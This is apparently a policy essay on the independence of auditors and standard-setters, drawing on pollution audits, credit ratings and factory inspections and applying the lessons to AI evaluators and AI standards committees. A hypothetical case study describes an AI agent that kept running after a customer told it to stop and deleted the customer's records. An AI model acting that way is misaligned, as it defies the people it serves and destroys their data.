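About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimated fall was partly due to a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

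The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them, and did little elsewhere.

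Every factory in the new system got all four changes at once, so the experiment cannot show which ones produced the results. The sample was too small to test them separately. The researchers also argue that some of the changes would fail alone. If a pool paid the auditors but factories still chose them, factories could shop for a lenient one. If an authority assigned auditors but set the fee below cost, the auditors would skip measurements. Without re-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and do no better work.

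Some evidence hints at the separate effects of the four changes, though none comes from a randomised comparison. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Auditors in the old system became more accurate after a surprise re-check at one of their factories, presumably because they realised it could happen again. A government that copied only one of the four changes would have to guess how well it would work.

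The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, although they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect could fade after two years if, for example, the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

Re-checking would be harder for AI evaluators. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same outlet ten days later using the same standard method. To repeat an AI evaluation, a second team would need access to the same version of the model with the same safeguards active, and both teams would have to agree on what counts as the same test.

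### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. In 1970 Moody's switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issue bonds, and its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the four-year gap as a natural experiment, comparing Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances would not explain this, because it should have lifted Moody's ratings of those bonds too.

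The rise was modest, averaging about a fifth of a rating category. It cut the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. However, S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. The inequality predicts this pattern, because the temptation grows with *V*.

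Ratings can rise without becoming less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) looks at the same switches by Moody's and S&P and finds that the agencies became better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that investors paid. One possible reason is that companies share private information more readily with a rater they have a contract with, so some of S&P's upgrades may have reflected good news it hadn't known before. This explains less well why the upgrades were concentrated among high-fee bonds, although large issuers may also have had more to share. Payment could have both given the agency better information and made it a little more lenient towards the issuer.

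Charging an assessment's readers does not remove bias either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports evidence that investor-paid ratings can be biased towards the positions the agency's clients hold. The bias was weaker for companies whose investors were more sophisticated and better able to spot it.

Before the financial crisis of 2008, rating agencies were too lenient with mortgage-backed securities, giving them high grades. Heavy losses on those securities then helped to destabilise the financial system. Moody's employees alleged in congressional hearings that, after going public, the company had encouraged staff to focus on revenue and market share.

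At least one credit rating agency had staff who could see the risk in the securities it rated, but it did not rely on their judgement when it set the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by John Griffin and Dragon Tang of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities that repackage other debts. The agency's surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the size of the disagreement between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

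Issuers had been paying for their own credit ratings for three decades before the 2008 financial crisis, so issuer payment cannot be its only cause. Many countries had also written credit ratings into their financial rules. When a rule requires a rating, some buyers care more about getting the grade than about its accuracy, and a lenient agency can sell it to them. Mandatory AI audits could create the same kind of demand.

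### Who pays for factory inspections

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyses 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The brand paid for some audits, and the factory or its agent paid for others. The paper compares different audits of the same factory to control for differences between factories that stay the same over time.

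Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit (about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5). They recorded 4% fewer when someone on the team had inspected that factory before. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses found about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two.

These effects are much smaller than the one in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that paid for its audit usually had little power to replace the auditor, so *d* was low. In Gujarat, the factory both chose and paid the auditor. The two settings differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that the power to choose the assessor may matter more than who pays.

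Unlike the Gujarat experiment, the factory study neither randomly assigned who paid nor had a second team re-check the findings, so the true number of violations is unknown. A count of recorded violations can also miss the worst pressure on auditors, because such pressure can keep violations out of the report. Auditors told Human Rights Watch about requests to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones only orally or in separate emails.

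Independence can make an audit worse. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) includes a study, written with Short and Toffel, of a global clothing brand that used both its own staff and outside firms to audit suppliers. The brand's staff recorded more violations than the outside firms did. The study distinguishes shilling (covering up faults to protect the audited company) from shirking (cutting corners to save money). An outside firm may have less reason to shill, but it can shirk more easily because nobody is watching it closely.

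The outside firms did better in markets where the brand's own staff also carried out some audits. Those audits may have worked like the re-checks in Gujarat, by giving the brand results to compare with the firms' own. This probably depends on the brand wanting to know the truth. A brand that profited from its suppliers' bad conditions and expected no scandal would have no reason to check carefully.

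### When reputation keeps auditors honest

Defenders of the auditee-pays model reply that an auditor's business depends on being trusted. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of credit ratings, sets out the argument that a rating agency relies so heavily on investors' confidence that no single fee is worth the risk of losing it. But the study also cites several papers that found the payment model did affect ratings.

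Damage to reputation counts toward *L* in the inequality. In the earlier example, an auditor needed to have $24 million at risk to have a reason to be honest. An auditor with at least eight clients worth $3 million each would have that much at risk without any fine, provided that all of them would leave if it were caught.

Many clients would not leave an auditor known for leniency, because a company that wants an easy pass may prefer one. Duflo and colleagues think that auditors in Gujarat had a reason to build that kind of reputation. Reputation does more to keep auditors accurate when the people who rely on the report also choose the auditor, as the insurers who backed the early ship registers did. Even in Gujarat, though, there was some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

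*The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel's review of research on financial auditors, regulatory monitors and factory auditors, found that monitors tend to be more lenient when they face more competition. A client with many alternatives can leave more easily. Having only a few large auditors does not always prevent leniency, even though each has more to lose. Arthur Andersen was one of the largest accounting firms in the world when it approved Enron's accounts, and a few big agencies dominated credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

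For reputation to keep assessors careful, their mistakes must also be discovered. A borrower's default exposes a bad bond rating. If an AI evaluator wrongly reports that a model could not help someone make a biological weapon, years may pass without an attack, and the evaluator will look no worse than a careful rival. Reputation should work better for common failures, such as a model that leaks private data, because customers will soon notice them.

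### Testing the remedies

With a pooled fund, the client can't withhold the fee but can still choose a friendlier auditor next year. Gujarat combined the pool with random assignment of auditors, so there is no evidence that a pool would work alone. The fund's manager must also set a fee that covers the work. For AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest several sources of money, including a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy, and payments from businesses that use AI in high-stakes sectors. They think even a small levy could pay for many more audits, but they recommend no particular model because the evidence is so limited.

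An earlier reform dealt only with the timing of payment. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which rating agencies would charge upfront. Issuers could no longer wait to see a rating before paying for it, but they could still take their next bond to another agency.

**Assignment by a third party** has the most direct support, though again only as part of a package. It takes away the client's power to reward leniency. The objection is that annual reassignment would waste what an auditor had taken time to learn about a complicated client. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. A three-year term would still keep *d* near zero, as long as the client could neither end it early nor influence the next draw. In AI, only two or three evaluators may have the skills to test for a particular danger, so a random draw would have few candidates.

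Auditors who are assigned to companies have one less reason to lie, but assignment doesn't motivate them to work hard. Lucas (2023) makes a related argument about rating agencies in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, saying critics are wrong to expect more accurate ratings just from ending the incentive to inflate them. Someone still needs to check an assigned auditor's work or reward its accuracy.

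Insurers could pay the assessor instead. Their early role in ship and fire inspection supports this idea, and Brundage and colleagues regard them as natural funders of AI audits. But an insurer has no financial reason to care about losses above its policy limit. If a policy pays out at most $50 million, the insurer gains nothing from learning that an accident might cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion. The evidence on investor-paid ratings also suggests that a payer's own financial position can influence the findings, even when the payer is not the company under assessment.

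Gujarat already required auditors to rotate every three years, and its audits were still badly corrupted. Rotation reduces *V* by limiting how long one client can keep paying, but a lenient auditor can still win the next client. Rotation may help a little, however. Short and colleagues found a 4% drop in violations when an individual auditor returned, and Palmarozzo's chapter found that audits improved when the brand changed the auditing firm, beyond the benefit of changing the individual auditors. Three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation of company auditors in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

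**Bans on consulting.** An auditor that also sells advice has more to lose from an unhappy client, so a ban reduces *V*. Short and Toffel's review found that monitors are more lenient when they can sell other services to the company they monitor. US law now restricts the services that company auditors and rating agencies can offer the companies they assess. But under a ban the company still pays the audit fee, and in Gujarat a fee of a few hundred dollars was enough to corrupt the result.

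### Revenue limits with only a few developers

Another remedy is to cap the share of an assessor's income that can come from one client, which other fields often set at 10% or 15% of total fees. The idea is that an auditor can afford to lose a small client, and that lying for one would put its business with many others at risk.

The inequality suggests roughly where to set a limit. Suppose an auditor would lose its entire business if someone exposed a false report. Honesty then pays only if the client's share of that business is no more than *p* divided by *d*. With the earlier numbers, that is 0.05 ÷ 0.4, or 12.5%, so a 10% limit would be strict enough but a 15% limit would not. A higher chance of discovery would make a looser limit safe.

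Frontier AI has too few developers for either limit to work easily. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists six companies that agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. If these six were an auditor's only clients and paid equal fees, each would provide 16.7% of its income, which is above even the 15% limit. With only two of them as clients, the auditor would depend on each for half its income. Under a 10% limit, an auditor that charged one developer $3 million would need total fees of at least $30 million, equivalent to ten clients of that size.

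A large accounting or product-testing firm could meet the limit immediately, because AI audits would be a small part of its income. But such a firm has many other services to sell to the developers it audits, which brings back the problem that consulting bans are meant to solve. Its AI team might also depend on one developer even if the firm as a whole does not. A rule could apply the limit to the team's income as well as the firm's.

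Specialist evaluators would have to find other customers, such as smaller developers, governments, or hospitals and banks that use AI. Grants would help if the rule counted all income and not only fees. A regulator could also start with a higher limit and lower it as the market grew, while requiring evaluators to disclose their largest clients. Introducing the limit too early could force small evaluators to turn down the developers whose models most need checking.

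Revenue limits also don't cover dependence on access. An evaluator that earned 5% of its income from a developer would be well under the limit, but might still avoid offending that developer if most of its research needed early access to the developer's models.

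## Who writes AI safety standards, and whose interests are represented?

Even an honest, independent assessor can pass a dangerous product if the standard it applies is weak. Two committees write many of the formal standards for AI. SC 42 belongs jointly to ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ISO's counterpart for electrical technology. JTC 21 belongs to CEN and CENELEC, the equivalent European bodies, and is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act.

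Countries vote in both committees, through national standards bodies such as the UK's BSI and France's AFNOR. Companies cannot vote, but they employ many of the people who draft the standards, and they help decide how their countries vote.

### From proposal to publication

The two committees follow similar steps:

| Stage | SC 42 | JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Member countries vote on whether to start, and some must promise to send experts | The European Commission requests standards to support a law |
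| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | Experts in a working group write the text, sometimes starting from an ISO/IEC standard |
| Committee draft | Countries comment until the committee reaches consensus | The working group finalises the draft |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote and send comments | National bodies collect comments from the public and vote |
| Final ballot | Countries vote again, unless the enquiry draft needed no technical changes | National bodies hold a "Formal Vote", which they can now skip for some AI standards |
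| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard | CEN and CENELEC publish it, and the Commission decides whether to give it legal effect |

The current ISO/IEC Directives, the two organizations' procedural rules, define consensus as general agreement with no sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important part of the interests concerned (ISO/IEC, 2026). Agreement need not be unanimous, but the committee must have tried to take everyone's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments.

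A draft must also pass a vote with two thresholds, according to a 2026 summary by the Japanese Standards Association (JSA). At least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against. Votes from observer countries count only towards the second threshold. Abstentions, and votes against without technical reasons, are not counted.

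These rules give a lot of power to the countries that vote. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an Oxford study by Roberts and Ziosi, reports that SC 42 has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. If 33 of the 45 abstained and no observer voted, a draft could pass with nine votes in favour and three against. If one of the nine voted against instead, a third of the votes would be against and the draft would fail. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that members from the Global South often abstain because they have taken less part in the work.

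### One company in several delegations

Each country's position comes from its mirror committee, a national group that follows the work of the international or European committee. Its members usually include companies, academics and a few charities. A company with offices in several countries can pay to join the standards body in each and help write several countries' positions, while a small German firm can join only the German body.

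*Bias baked in*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an anonymous expert who had seen people from seven countries make very similar points. The expert took this for agreement until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen employees of one company defend each other's comments from different national delegations. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees made the same complaint about ISO/IEC, where every country has one vote whatever its size.

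Microsoft employees regularly head the German, British and Irish delegations to JTC 21, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). The head of a delegation has to present the position its mirror committee agreed on, so Microsoft doesn't gain three votes, but its staff do have some influence over what the committee decides and how that position is argued.

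### How a committee's wording gains legal weight

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities treat the company as complying with the legal requirements that the standard covers. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but most are likely to use the standard because it is the easiest route.

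The AI Act requires that the risks remaining in a "high-risk" AI system, such as one used in hiring or policing, be "acceptable", but legislators did not define how much risk is acceptable. In practice, the standards JTC 21 writes will largely determine that. Most providers of these systems can assess themselves, without a notified body, so the way they interpret a vague standard may get no outside scrutiny before a product goes on sale.

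A dispute over the meaning of "risk" delayed the start of work on the AI Act's quality management standard by more than a year. Some members of JTC 21, with strong backing from large US technology companies, wanted to use ISO/IEC 42001. But that standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. An expert who sat on both JTC 21 and the ISO/IEC committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO/IEC definition would have let companies weigh human rights against profit. The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote its own standard, EN 18286.

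EN 18286 is the first AI Act standard to gain legal effect. National bodies approved it in June 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, says that a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. The presumption does not extend to the Act's other requirements, such as those on data or human oversight.

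Other standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), and a draft on cybersecurity both went out for enquiry in May 2026. The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025. Legislators gave the delay as one reason for amending the Act in *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), and the Act will now take full effect only in 2028.

To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let JTC 21 publish some delayed standards straight after a successful enquiry, without the Formal Vote. The committee would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). CEN and CENELEC also asked for small drafting groups of already active experts, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*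 (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union federation. Several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus, the law firm CMS reported. EN 18286 seems to have gone through a final vote anyway, since iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* records that one closed on 11 June 2026.

None of this covers general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. The EU uses a voluntary code of practice for those, which independent chairs drafted with considerable input from the developers.

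### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from identifying one another. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for profiles that mentioned the committee. It added people whom others had described as members, and a few more found in sources such as conference biographies.

The search found 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, a combined corporate share of 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for US ones, including four each at Microsoft and IBM.

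Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that the list is incomplete. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 and none of the 57 missing people worked for business, the corporate share would be 39%. If all of them did, it would be 68%. Neither extreme is likely, but the estimate depends heavily on which experts mention their committee work on LinkedIn.

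JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness surveyed members in March 2025 and got a different result from Corporate Europe Observatory's. The Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders can't check how many people replied because the results are on a platform that requires a login. The two counts may differ partly because of how they classify people, since a self-employed consultant might count as independent in the survey and as a consultant in Corporate Europe Observatory's figures. It is hard to say which count is more accurate.

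The figures for national committees are more reliable because they are based on the committees' actual membership. Corporate interests held 56% of the places in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands. Civil society held 4% of the places in France and two of 89 in the UK. These figures probably matter more than the JTC 21 figure, because the national committees, known as mirror committees, decide how their countries vote. However, they cover only three countries, and few others publish their committees' membership.

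Even an accurate head count can understate companies' influence. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. Of seven related ISO/IEC standards with a named editor, six had editors from companies. A consultant may also speak for an undisclosed client.

A head count can also make companies look more powerful than they are, because they don't all want the same thing. DEKRA, which had two people on the list, sells product testing and inspection and could gain from stricter requirements. A medical device maker may want more documentation for a Microsoft model than Microsoft wants to provide. The companies that wanted ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard also failed to get it, despite their numbers. Some interviewees suspected that large companies were happy with the delay, but offered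 no direct evidence.

A better test would be to compare each draft with the previous one and trace the changes to the people who proposed them. Outsiders cannot do this while the drafts and comments are confidential.

### What fifty insiders told the Oxford researchers

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, use them or work on rival initiatives, focusing on standards meant to make large language models fairer. They chose people for their different perspectives, so the interviews cannot show what share of experts hold a view, but they help explain how some members gain influence over others.

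Interviewees repeatedly mentioned the time that standards work takes. One said that big technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Interviewees named civil society, smaller companies and the Global South as under-represented, although one said that the AI standards process was the most diverse they had worked on.

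Interviewees also said that several leading AI developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from standards work, which complicates the idea that "Big Tech" runs everything. Roberts and Ziosi attribute this absence to the companies having no tradition of writing standards and little need for them. Internet companies had to agree on common standards for their products to work together, but an AI model works without a safety standard. Developers have put more effort into faster-moving industry groups.

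When frontier AI developers are absent from standards bodies, experts at older technology companies may write the rules for frontier AI without the people who know the newest models best. The developers may then feel no obligation to follow those rules. A developer-led standards body would include them, but it would also give them far more control over the text.

Some questions may not suit a technical committee. One interviewee pointed out that a US rule of thumb for spotting discrimination, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, would be illegal to apply in the UK. A committee can describe how to measure the gap between two groups, but how large a gap society should tolerate is a political choice that engineers have no special claim to make.

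Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional bodies should standardise well-established practices and leave the newest test methods to quicker organisations, such as government AI safety institutes and industry consortia. This seems sensible for speed, since an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months and a model may be obsolete by then. But it would move some of the most important technical choices to groups that may not hold national votes or public enquiries. Many of these groups also depend on close contact with developers.

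### The case for heavy industry participation

The Commission defends the large role of companies by arguing that writing standards requires technical expertise, much of which is in industry. Someone who has run a model in a hospital knows which log files exist and which tests are feasible. Without such people, a committee could easily write requirements that nobody can meet or check.

Companies also supply the labour of reading hundreds of pages and attending meetings. Experts typically cover their own travel and hotel costs. If companies withdrew their staff, the AI Act standards would be even later than they are. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, note that governments delegate this work partly because they lack the expertise and a standard is easier to update than a law.

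The third argument is that companies are more willing to adopt a standard they helped to write. This argument matters for SC 42, whose standards are voluntary, because Roberts and Ziosi found that few AI standards had been widely adopted. The argument is weaker for JTC 21, because the presumption of conformity already gives companies a strong reason to follow a harmonised standard, even one they dislike.

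Expertise can also be hard to separate from self-interest. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change. The submission may well be the best text available, but it is unlikely to contain a requirement that the company doesn't meet.

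### Can the Commission's veto protect the public?

The strongest existing check is the Commission's power to refuse to cite a standard, which leaves it without legal effect. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all of its drafts and found several problems, including requirements with the wrong level of detail. The Commission used to hire consultants from Ernst & Young to assess standards. After Corporate Europe Observatory pointed out that Ernst & Young had industry clients and staff on JTC 21, the Commission confirmed that the firm would not assess the AI standards.

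The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that the Commission will use its power to reject standards. But while the Commission can check that a standard matches the law, it says it may not interfere in the technical content of one that does. A vague legal requirement gives it little to check against. If the Act asks only for "acceptable" risk, a lenient standard and a demanding one could both match.

Refusing a standard also causes delay. The Commission could write its own "common specifications" to replace a bad standard, but it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no current plans to do so. With the standards already late, committee members may reasonably expect it to accept a mediocre draft. Hennessy and Mügge also warn that heavy intervention by the Commission could damage the legitimacy of the whole European system. The veto covers only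 standards intended to have legal effect under EU law, so it does not protect a country that adopts an SC 42 standard directly.

### Opening the drafts and the membership list

The public can comment on a draft European standard at the enquiry stage. By then the experts have spent months or years settling the main choices, and under the 2025 shortcut even a good comment might not be addressed until the next edition. Earlier working documents are confidential. The Commission argues that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose national members sell standards.

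Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman's decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 2026), found no maladministration. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

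The commercial argument is much weaker for a list of members than for drafts, because people don't buy standards to find out who wrote them. CEN and CENELEC could publish each expert's employer, and any client a consultant has on that subject, without releasing the drafts. Some experts might be less frank if outsiders could see whom they worked for. Disclosure still seems worthwhile when the text may gain legal force, and experts would have less reason to hold back if the bodies kept individual remarks private.

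Standards bodies could also invite comments on early drafts. The US standards agency, NIST, has begun to do this with "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it then feeds into the formal process. This helps people who can spare an afternoon to comment but not 18 months for committee work. Some civil society experts told Roberts and Ziosi that they would have no real influence without full participation. They have a point, since a committee can ignore a comment more easily than a member who attends every meeting.

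### Paying for civil society's time

The EU funds four organisations to represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses in standard-setting, though none of them can vote. On average it gives about €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental body ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union body ETUC, while Small Business Standards receives €1.65 million. These sums have to cover every subject from toys to machinery.

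Funding has still given some groups an active role in standards work. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for risk management and quality management. ECOS appears mostly to observe. The funded groups at least gained positions from which they could influence the text, though no study has shown how much they changed it.

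Funding for participants needs to last. Roberts and Ziosi heard that irregular participants slow the work down, because new people reopen questions that the group had nearly settled. A one-year grant could therefore end just as its recipient had learned enough to be useful. Small, continuing grants, which Roberts and Ziosi recommend for academics and the Global South, would help more. Grants for national participation would also bring civil society closer to where votes are cast.

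### Balancing the seats

Corporate Europe Observatory wants standards committees to follow the rules for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied, correctly, that this rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems. Recusal would not help much either, because a general standard affects nearly every company on the committee.

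Limiting each interest's share of the seats would still let companies take part. Lloyd's Register divided its committee in a similar way after the 1834 merger. For AI standards, the limit would have to apply to the national mirror committees, because unbalanced committees could still rewrite or vote down a balanced working group's draft.

A quota for civil society members would be difficult to fill. The British committee had only two, so a rule reserving a quarter of its seats for civil society would have limited it to eight people. Civil society groups would need funding before any such quota was introduced. In the meantime, standards bodies could count all of a company's employees and paid consultants as one interest when judging whether a committee has reached consensus, even if they sit in seven different delegations. To do this, standards bodies would first need to know who the consultants'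 clients are.

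## What should happen when a member's own organisation is the case study?

Recusal does little when a committee is writing a general standard, but it can do more when the committee is examining one event at one company. AI standards committees are likely to find themselves examining events at members' own employers, because developers' staff sit on the committees and incidents at developers are some of the best evidence about what goes wrong.

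A hypothetical committee of twelve is writing a standard for how to stop AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Five members work for developers (two for Alder, two for Birch and one for Cedar), and the other seven come from universities, charities and public bodies. One of Alder's agents kept running after a customer told it to stop, and deleted the customer's records. The committee wants to use the incident as a case study, so it has to decide what Alder's two members may do.

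### Six possible responses

The options run from weakest to strongest, and each of the first five leaves Alder's members with some influence.

| Response | What Alder's members can still do |
|---|---|
| Disclose the interest | Everything, including writing the findings and voting on them |
| Abstain from voting | Argue for a lenient text until the vote starts |
| Leave the discussion | Read the drafts and lobby colleagues in private |
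| Lose access to drafts | Lobby without knowing what the text says, and keep their seats empty for the case |
| Be replaced for this case | Return for the committee's other work, alongside the people who judged their employer |
| Be barred from membership | Give evidence as outsiders |

Recusal usually means some mixture of the middle four, so a rule that tells members only to "recuse themselves" is too vague. One member may skip the vote while another stays away for months.

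### Disclosure can backfire

Disclosure is the easiest response, and *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) found it in virtually every policy on conflicts of interest. The best-known experiments on it are discouraging. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. People who knew about this conflict did not discount the advice enough. The advisers also exaggerated more after disclosing it, partly because the warning made them feel entitled to and partly to offset the discount they expected. A follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), again found that disclosure could lead advisers to give more biased advice.

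Disclosure does better in other experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduced the harm in some of them. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Colleagues may find it harder to spot bias in an Alder engineer who sincerely believes that the customer gave a confusing instruction. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also found that compulsory disclosure can make a conflict worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

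The harm may be smaller on a standards committee than in these experiments, because committee members are experts who can check some of Alder's claims and will meet Alder's staff again. Every stronger measure also depends on disclosure, since nobody can apply a recusal rule to an interest they don't know about. The experiments are a reason to add stronger measures to disclosure.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticise the panel's first report for naming its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and for including no declarations of individual members' interests. An early draft of the UN resolution would have made experts disclose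 "financial, professional, and personal interests that may affect impartiality or independence", according to Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*.

Tucker and colleagues stress that the missing declarations are not evidence of capture. They compare how three organisations handle members' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes each member's form in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps the forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. Confidential forms may encourage franker answers, but outsiders then have to trust the reviewers. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish itemised declarations and to set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules. Their article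 discloses that one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

### Do financial ties change votes?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on new drugs, and their votes offer some of the best evidence on whether conflicts of interest affect decisions. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, studied the financial interests and votes of 1,379 members. The data covered almost 16,000 votes at about 380 meetings over 15 years, according to the journal that published the study (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016). Members whose only financial ties were to the drug's sponsor were more likely to vote in its favour, but members with ties to several companies showed no such bias.

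AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened* reports that, at a later conference, the same researcher put the overall difference for members with a tie to the sponsor at about 10 percentage points. On average, ten such members would add one favourable vote, which is a small effect but could decide a close vote.

The votes do not prove that money changed anyone's mind, because a company may hire consultants who already favour its drug. The finding about exclusive ties is probably more relevant to AI committees. Alder's two members have one employer, which pays their whole salary, so their tie is exclusive and stronger than a typical consultant's.

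The FDA once proposed barring members with financial conflicts from voting, but dropped the idea from its final policy, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Policy Allows Members With Financial Conflicts To Vote*. The main objection, described in a report from the Searle Civil Justice Institute, is that strict limits could deprive the agency of expertise and lead to worse decisions. Pham-Kanter also opposes simply counting ties, telling Relias Media that "we will lose some good along with the bad". Outsiders need to know how the FDA decides which ties to accept. The GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, recommended in 2026 that the FDA publish how it determines members' conflicts.

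Some medical bodies require abstention. *Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2017 edited by the Japan Esophageal Society* bars members of the guideline committee from voting if they have a tie to the maker of a relevant drug or device, or to one of its competitors, or if they wrote a paper on which the guidelines rest. The rule relies on members to declare their own conflicts at the meeting. It applies to the vote, so a member with a conflict may already have persuaded the others during the discussion.

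### Experts who can speak but not decide

The WHO's cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), convenes working groups to judge whether substances cause cancer. Companies pay for many of the studies, so some of the best-informed scientists have conflicts of interest. *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* (Cogliano, Baan and colleagues, 2004) describes how IARC created the role of "invited specialist" for these scientists.

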